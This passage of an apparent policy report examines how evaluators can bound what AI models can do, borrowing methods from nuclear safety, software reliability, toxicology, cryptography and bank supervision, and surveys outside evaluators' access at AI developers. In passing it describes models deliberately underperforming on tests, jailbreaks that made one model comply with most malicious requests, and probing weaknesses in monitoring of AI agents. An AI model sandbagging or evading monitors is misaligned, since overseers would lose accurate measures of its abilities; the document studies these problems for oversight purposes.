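The method failed badly on the marathon. When Tilburg University announced the first sprint estimate, it also said that men could improve the marathon record by no more than 49 seconds. The record was then 2:04:55 (Men's Fitness, *Marathon world record*, 2026), so the limit was 2:04:06. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017), a bachelor's thesis, used newer data and estimated that a record of 2:02:57 could fall by about three minutes. In April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, a time that World Athletics has ratified (KBC, *Sabastian Sawe's sub-two-hour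 marathon ratified by World Athletics*). He beat the first limit by more than four and a half minutes and the second by about half a minute.

Better shoes probably explain part of the difference. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) found significant evidence that a new generation of running shoes had improved top times between 2001 and 2019. It estimated that the chance of an official marathon under two hours would rise above 10% only by 2025. Sawe and the runner-up, who also finished in under two hours, wore a new shoe weighing less than 100 grams, according to NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026). The statisticians had estimated what athletes could do under the conditions of the time, which later changed.

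A fitted endpoint therefore needs a stable population. AI models are not a stable population because developers release stronger models every few months and new scaffolds improve old ones, much as the shoes improved the runners. Evaluators could fix one model and one scaffold and vary only the prompts, but the endpoint would then apply only to that scaffold. Sprinters also have strong reasons to run their fastest in competition, whereas a developer may prefer a low score and a model may deliberately perform below its ability.

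### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor accident

If a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water, its fuel rods heat up. US rules require the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers cannot stage the accident in a working plant, so they simulate it. They don't know the exact value of every input, such as the power of the hottest rod, so they draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges, run the simulation and record the highest cladding temperature. They repeat this with new random inputs, using a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks to work out how many runs they need.

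Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. One random run stays below T with probability 0.95, so n independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The hottest of the n runs is below T only if all of them are. The probability of this is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the fewest runs whose highest temperature is at least T with 95% confidence. Engineers call that temperature a 95/95 bound.

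The derivation does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the temperature distribution. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

This simplicity often makes the bound much too high. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested the formula on a bell curve, where the true 95% point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the formula gave 2.313, about 41% too high. Engineers can reduce the excess by doing more runs, because the second-highest of 93 runs or the third-highest of 124 also gives a 95/95 bound. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024)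 compares how conservative these choices are.

Mendizábal Sanz, who works for Spain's nuclear regulator, also separates two sources of error. He writes the true temperature as

Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

Here M is the simulation, and X and C are its inputs and adjustable parameters. D is the difference between the simulation and a real reactor. Runs with randomly chosen values of X and C sample the uncertainty in them, but every run leaves out D, so more runs cannot reveal it.

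Computer codes used by Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, had an error of this kind. They did not adequately account for uranium fuel conducting heat less well as it ages. In December 2011, Westinghouse told the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that this effect could raise the peak temperature at one plant by more than 100°F. The NRC warned that correcting the error could push the results for several plants above the 2,200°F limit. The Westinghouse methods the NRC names in connection with the error include ASTRUM, which relies on random runs and Wilks's formula.

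An AI evaluator can satisfy the assumption of random sampling, at least for a narrow claim. Suppose a program generates practice networks at random, and an attack on each has 32 steps, as in AISI's The Last Ones. The evaluator runs a model once on each of 59 new networks and records how many steps it completes, which gives more information than recording only that each run failed. If the best run completes 22 steps, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of further runs on such networks will complete no more than 22.

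Here, D is the difference between the test and a real attack, including any elicitation gap, and it may be much larger than the error in a reactor code. Nuclear engineers can compare their codes with physical experiments, but AI evaluators can rarely compare a test with a real attack.

### Failure rates too low to test

A 95/95 bound allows one run in twenty to exceed it. Makers of aircraft control software must make far stronger claims, typically that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers explain why testing cannot support such claims.

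Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and 95% confidence takes three times as long under the rule for tests without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would reduce that to about 342 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer should expect after software has run for a long time without failure. Suppose the engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the software will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). Software that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving another year, unless the engineer has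 other evidence that it is reliable.

If n separate attempts have failed, the corresponding formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + s + 1) that the next s attempts will all fail too. For the payroll server, the probability that another fifty attempts will all fail is 51/101, or about 50%. This assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. A developer could justify a higher figure with good evidence, from outside the fifty runs, that the task was far beyond the model.

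Engineers had hoped to avoid the long tests by building several versions of a program and letting them vote. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show the failures were independent without about as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to find the same problems hard.

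The objection applies to an AI developer that multiplies small probabilities from several tests or safeguards. Three safeguards that each stop 99% of attacks will together let through one attack in a million only if an attack that defeats one is no more likely to defeat the others.

Whether an AI developer needs to rule out such low rates depends on the number of attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 1% may be enough to show that an expert with a small budget will probably fail. But if the public made ten million attempts a day at some harmful task, a success rate of one in a million would produce ten successes a day. Ruling out that rate would take about three million runs without a success.

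### Tenfold margins in toxicology

Toxicologists can rarely give people harmful doses, so they test animals and add a safety margin. They fit a curve to the share of animals harmed at each dose and find the benchmark dose, which raises that share by a small, fixed amount, often ten percentage points. Because the curve is uncertain, they use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. They then divide by ten in case humans are more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. They may divide further if important studies are missing.

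For example, if the benchmark dose of a solvent in rats is 20 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, with a lower limit of 12 mg, the dose considered safe for people is 12 divided by 100, or 0.12 mg per kilogram a day.

The factors work if humans respond in the same way as the animals and their sensitivity differs by a limited amount. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six needed intensive care for organ failure. The antibody had strongly activated certain immune cells in the volunteers, but the same kind of cells had not responded to it in the monkeys. The monkeys' tolerance of a high dose was therefore poor evidence of what people could tolerate.

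AI developers face a similar gap between the test and the outcome they care about, and they could easily apply a fixed margin too. It would not make sense for a success rate, because multiplying any rate above 10% by ten gives more than 100%. It would have to apply to a quantity with no maximum, such as the length of a task or the attacker's budget. If the danger began with 40-hour tasks, a tenfold margin would require the upper limit on a model's time horizon to stay below four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, so a developer using this rule could not have ruled out the danger.

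Toxicologists can also check their factors against chemicals for which they have both human and animal data. AI developers have only scattered cases, such as Naptime, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score roughly 35-fold. As in the TGN1412 trial, the earlier results would have given no reason to allow so large a margin, and a factor of ten would not have been enough.

### Ciphers that nobody has broken yet

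Cryptographers cannot prove that most of the ciphers in use are secure. They publish each design, invite everyone to attack it, and measure its strength by the best attack anyone finds. AES-128, a standard cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger presented the best published attack on the full cipher in 2011, and it is only about four times faster than trying every key.

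Cipher designers also build in a margin. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and apart from the attack behind that fourfold saving, published attacks only work on versions with seven rounds or fewer.

These numbers are reassuring only if many capable people have attacked the cipher and would have announced a success. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, seemed to meet this condition. Cryptographers had proposed the idea behind it in 2011, and designers hoped it would resist even quantum computers. In July 2022, the US standards agency NIST kept it as a candidate for standardisation. Within weeks, Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program broke the smallest version, meant to be about as strong as AES-128, in about an hour on a single processor core.

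The attack broke even the version of SIKE with the largest keys in less than a day. It used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which few people who worked on SIKE had thought to apply. Eleven years of failed attacks had therefore been weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because the people attempting them had similar training. AES deserves more trust because cryptographers have attacked it for more than twice as long with a wider range of methods, but a new idea could still weaken it.

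Closed models do not meet the condition of open attack, because their developers choose who may test them, and often for how long and with what access. Open-weight models come closer, since anyone can retrain them, but most people who do so are trying to make the model more useful, not to show that it is dangerous. Outside testers also have little time. NIST spent about three years choosing AES from public candidates before anyone had to rely on it, whereas a frontier model is in public use from the day of its release and out of date within months.

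### What AI evaluators could adopt

Random sampling carries over best because the evaluators can control it. For the payroll server, they would need a program that generates varied networks, and they would have to fix its settings before seeing how the model performed. Someone with no stake in the result would choose the random numbers, and every run would count, including those that crashed. Fifty-nine runs at $50 each would cost $2,950, so most of the expense would be in making the networks realistic.

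Developers could look for the error that sampling cannot reveal by inviting outside experts to attack their bounds, as cryptographers do with new schemes. They would give the experts a helpful-only model and several months to work on it, let them fine-tune it, and pay them for raising the score. Each bound would then come with a record of who had tried to exceed it, for how long and by what methods. The breaking of SIKE is a reason to recruit people from different fields, not just more people from the same one. The experts could not always publish a successful method as cryptographers do, because it might help real attackers, but they could publish the score it reached.

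Such a record would also supply the data for a margin. Each time a developer stated a bound, somebody could later compare it with the best performance anyone had obtained from the same model. With 59 such comparisons, the largest ratio of best performance to stated bound would be a 95/95 bound on the elicitation gap, by Wilks's formula. The guarantee would hold only if the models were like a random sample from a stable population that included the next one. Successive models from one company are closely related, and a new ability can change how much a scaffold helps, so the ratio would be only a rough guide. It would still be a better basis for a margin than a round number like ten.

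## What people outside the developer can establish

When a model is closed, its developer decides whether outside experts may try to disprove an upper bound on what the model can do, as cryptographers try to break a cipher. People without that permission can still test whatever the developer sells or publishes. They can refute an upper bound with these tests much more easily than they can establish one.

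Suppose a developer's model fails to break into any of 300 randomly generated payroll networks, and the developer claims that it breaks into at most about 1% of such networks. An outsider runs the same model on 59 new networks, for $2,950, and sees three successes. If the claim were true, three or more successes would occur only about 2% of the time, so this result is strong evidence against the claim. If all 59 attempts had failed, the result would not have confirmed the claim, because 59 failures support an upper limit of 5%, not 1%.

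### Testing the public product

An outsider with an ordinary account is testing a product with safeguards, so if the model fails a task, the reason may be the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically significant result. A test of the public product also comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

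Academic papers often test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of them, it compares the models tested with the strongest public model at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

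The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers state the test date, and the researchers had to estimate most of the others. Among 746 papers that state the date, the median gap was 3.52 points. This smaller figure is based on more reliable dates, but researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Over the whole set, the gap grew by about four points a year.

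Many of the papers also say little about elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A regulator who reads that AI fails at network intrusion may be relying on a test of an old model that had no tools and little room to reason.

If nine small shortcomings each cut performance by 10% and their effects multiply, only 39% of the original performance is left. *Frontier Lag* presents this calculation as a simplification, since a better scaffold can partly make up for a weaker setting elsewhere.

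Both habits probably lower outsiders' estimates. But nobody reran the tests with stronger models, so the size of this bias is unknown, and some of the papers may still have reached the right conclusion.

### Testing open weights

An outsider who downloads a model's parameters can remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it or examine its internal activity without anyone's permission. The upper bound they estimate then depends on their skill and money.

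In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An upper bound on R1-0528's capabilities that counted its refusals as inability would therefore have been far too low.

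CAISI's comparison ranks the models but does not give an upper bound on what any of them can do. CAISI mostly tested the models as their developers had published them, and a team that retrained the DeepSeek models for intrusion might get higher scores. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners could build the sandbagging models for their auditing game from Meta's Llama because its weights are open, but the institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude Mythos Preview.

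### What each kind of access adds

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a closed model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, though the model may be a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives the evaluator access to the whole network. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to test it as separate matters. The table applies their account to upper bounds.

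| Access | What it adds to an upper bound | What the outsider still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A limit on what customers get from the protected product | The safeguards will hold |
| Helpful-only model | Failures that are not refusals | The model is not underperforming in some other way |
| Reasoning traces | Signs of whether a run failed through refusal, deliberate underperformance or a mistake | The written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |
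| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts miss, and a test of attackers who can train the model | The evaluator trains the model as well as those attackers could |
| Weights and activations | Attempts to switch off whatever suppresses an ability | Current tools can find it |
| Internal records | A check for better scaffolds, omitted runs and conflicting results | The records are complete |

Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. An evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a rare dangerous sentence without sampling millions of replies.

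Outside evaluators' access to internal records also varies. With the least access, they get only the developer's confirmation or denial of a statement, as when OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. With the most, they read full reports and transcripts and can see whether a low score came from a poor test or from safeguards that the developer had left on.

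Evaluators also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then received four days.

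A short deadline limits elicitation more than the number of runs, because an evaluator can run many attempts in parallel. But they have to use existing scaffolds and prompts, with no time to read failed transcripts, fix the setup and try again. A four-day test may therefore give a precise limit only on what the system can do with a poor setup.

SecureBio disclosed its shortage of time because it follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days, and they should have enough technical access to assess the property under test. The standard does not force developers to provide either, but readers can see when an evaluator lacked sufficient time or access.

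### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked METR and other outsiders to review its plan for making the model as dangerous as possible. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. OpenAI had first tried the method on o4-mini, and the preliminary results and transcripts came from that model, not gpt-oss.

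OpenAI kept the scope of METR's review narrow. It would consider recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk, used obtainable data, and could be carried out by its staff within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask what might happen if someone richer than its assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result.

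METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. By METR's tally, OpenAI adopted eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information, but not the single suggestion about safeguards. The counts may differ because METR classed one urgent request as only partly addressed.

The changes OpenAI adopted affected the bound in both directions. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, mattered most in deciding whether a model was High. METR asked for further checks on it, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the error, which lowered the inflated score, and retested every model. METR also asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted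 errors. This extra training made the search for a high score more thorough.

METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating was less successful. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the score, but it could not check what score would count as dangerous.

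METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says these conditions did not alter its conclusions. They did lead to the removal of a comparison between the draft and final paper on thresholds, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The account appeared in October 2025, more than two months after the model became publicly downloadable.

### Which parts are independent

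An outsider's name on a report doesn't show how much of the work they controlled. The tester, the method, the data and the danger threshold can each come from the developer or from someone else.

METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the review drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could question Anthropic's reasoning in detail, but it depended on the company for much of the evidence.

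| Case | Tester | Method | Data | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic test of a public product | Independent | Researchers' own | Own runs, with safeguards on | Usually none |
| CAISI's test of DeepSeek models | Independent | CAISI's own | Own runs | None |
| SecureBio's test of Astra | Independent | SecureBio's, cut to fit the time | Own runs, on access that OpenAI granted | OpenAI's |
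| METR's review of gpt-oss | Independent reviewer; OpenAI ran the tests | OpenAI's, with some changes from METR | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, undisclosed |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | Independent reviewer | Anthropic's argument, which METR assessed | Anthropic's records and METR's tests | Anthropic's, published |

None of these cases is independent in all four parts. CAISI came closest, but without a danger threshold its scores cannot show that a model is safe. A reviewer who works from the developer's data can find a bad inference but will usually miss a successful run that the developer left out. In the payroll server example, an outsider can avoid that problem by generating new networks and running the model on them. But if the developer sets the danger threshold at a 20% success rate, the outsider's careful upper bound of 5% still supports release.

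### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state how much they had to take on trust. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are higher when the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's word.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is recommended for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company, including from models it uses only internally. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception on any matter that could affect their conclusion.

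In the payroll case, an auditor at a low level might have to accept that the 300 logs it receives cover every run. At a higher level, it would compare the logs with the records of computing use, where any runs missing from the logs should leave a trace.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding would lapse automatically when one of its conditions no longer held. For example, a bound on the payroll task could lapse when the developer gave the model a new tool.

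The proposal includes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more demand for this work. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but developers, who would bear much of the cost, might choose different levels.

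### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can follow a model through training, observe how the company makes decisions about it and talk to employees. They could therefore start testing well before release and learn about a scaffold that raised the model's score but was left out of the published results.

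Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Without the architecture, METR would struggle to check an upper bound that Anthropic had inferred from a model's size.

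Anthropic's scheme has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. METR, in the top tier, has access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

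METR's work at Anthropic has included claims about capability. On 5 November, it published a review of the August report's section on automated research. The same month, it published its investigation of the pace of Anthropic's research.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

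These tasks matter to upper bounds only indirectly, because none of them checks a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Apollo found that training had rewarded models for subversion, or that monitors would not detect the reasoning behind it, OpenAI would have less reason to assume that its models perform as well as they can on capability tests.

The access is also much narrower than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships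 with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. These are pilots, and Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

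### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator. It can favour one with a reputation for leniency or drop one whose findings were damaging, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to please it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to regulators stationing resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), although banks do not choose their examiners.

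Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic considers this temporary and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They also run a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

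More than 100 AI researchers set out minimum conditions for independence in an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. Under the letter's conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do significant other business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. A developer can still pay its evaluator under these conditions, but the joint business group appears to break the one on other business. Anthropic's own criteria are stricter in one respect, because it says evaluators need economic independence from the company they assess. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture itself.

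METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has itself disclosed that it depends on AI companies for early access to models, doesn't pay for all the computing it uses, shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and has employees with close personal relationships at the companies. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

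Outside evaluators' rights to publish vary more than their funding does. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

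If Apollo had to redact the budget or the scaffold behind a score, readers would not know to whom the upper bound applied. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if assessors find that a published bound is too low, customers and regulators would keep relying on a false claim until the finding is published.

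Employees' remarks are even harder to publish. Apollo cannot use information from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that. This rule keeps gossip out of the findings, but it also gives the company control over whether an evaluator can use much of what it learns informally, such as a researcher's remark that a better scaffold exists.

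Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak have a reason to tell evaluators less.

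### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Details of training, computing and architecture are valuable to competitors, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry ideas between them without meaning to. Even limited access can expose such details, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out some of a model's size and architecture details.

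Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already protect confidential information with nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire and rooms where auditors read documents on site. This is a persuasive case for giving auditors access, but less so for publishing their findings, because the evidence itself sometimes has to stay secret. Under the Apollo agreement, OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property or for reasons of security or technical feasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator can at least list what it did not see, so that readers can discount the conclusion.

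Giving outside evaluators access to a helpful-only model also creates security risks. A dishonest evaluator could use the model to plan an attack, and a careless one could let it be stolen. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers and letting evaluators fine-tune and examine the model through a controlled interface that logs every action.

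Longer tests also take staff time and may delay a release, and the developer may change the model while the evaluators are still testing it. An embedded evaluator could start on early versions, then repeat only the most informative tests on the final one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

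Expertise is harder to supply. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and NPR quotes Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, as saying that people with the right skills will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude some of the best testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing teams from several organisations and setting waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

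Small teams can still find flaws in a developer's monitoring. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A single flaw is a useful finding in a test of monitoring. An upper bound on capability requires a search broad enough that finding nothing is evidence that the AI can't do more, which takes more people and time.

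Finally, outsiders often depend on the developer's tools. Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features than with ARC Prize's standard harness. Evaluators who use only independent software may therefore underestimate a model, but the developer's software may have faults that distort the results. Running both and keeping the higher score avoids most of this problem, though it takes more computing.

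When a closed model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer will deploy, even if it tests the model with a second harness. After release, the evaluator could rerun a set of harmless tasks from its earlier tests on the public product and compare the scores. If the scores differed greatly, the developer would have to explain why a bound measured on one version should hold for the other. The difference would not prove that the developer had swapped models, because developers adjust models right up to release.

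## How regulators in other fields check figures supplied by the regulated

Banks estimate how much they could lose, carmakers measure what their engines emit, and states that sign arms-control treaties declare that they comply. Like AI developers, they all benefit from a low figure. Regulators and foreign governments have had to find ways to check these figures, although the party that supplies them usually knows far more.

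### Banks' estimates of their own losses

A bank must hold capital, which is money from its owners that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Riskier business requires more capital, so a bank that reports lower risk can do more business with the same money. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) is an international standard for how bank supervisors should check those models.

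Each day, the bank states a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, which amounts to an upper bound at 99% confidence. Over 250 trading days, the supervisor counts the exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than the stated amount. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

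The table shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone if the days were independent. Coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within the bank's estimate, and it should be 99%.

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

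Even 250 results don't separate good models from mediocre ones very well. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model with 97% coverage understates the loss by about a fifth but still has a one in eight chance of being in the green zone. A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones, so the Basel Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its model's estimate by three to get its required capital. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose by 0.4 for five exceptions and 0.85 for nine, unless the bank could show that its model was sound. The supervisor didn't have to prove that anything was wrong. In the red zone, the multiplier rose automatically to four, increasing required capital by a third.

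The Basel Committee's current rules, *Internal models approach*, also count a day as an exception if the bank cannot supply the result or the estimate, so a bank cannot avoid an exception by losing records. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to a standard calculation set by the regulators.

### When the outcomes arrive slowly

Trading produces a result every day, but a loan may take years to default. In 2007, new rules let banks use their own models for loans too, by estimating each borrower's probability of default within a year. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the results in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new method. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show it had already used the model for at least three years.

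The banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, so for several years only some of the estimates they reported determined their capital. This let Behn and colleagues compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. They found that the estimated probability of default was 22–29% lower when it determined the bank's capital.

In every year from 2008 to 2012, the estimates that determined capital were below the actual default rate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

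Unexpected defaults during the financial crisis are unlikely to explain the gap, because it persisted during the recovery and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on the loans still under the old method. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The understatement was greater at banks with little capital to spare, which had more to gain from it.

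Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new method, and they do not allege fraud. The estimates were furthest from the truth for loans made after the reform, so the banks' incentives seem to have gradually made the models less accurate. An AI developer's estimates could become too low in the same way, through many small choices of prompt, scaffold and budget that each look reasonable.

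Annual validation did not stop banks from understating risk. Many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could easily check. Banks understated risk less for the few companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have been reluctant to report a low risk when the supervisor had another figure to compare it with.

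### A floor under the bank's own figure

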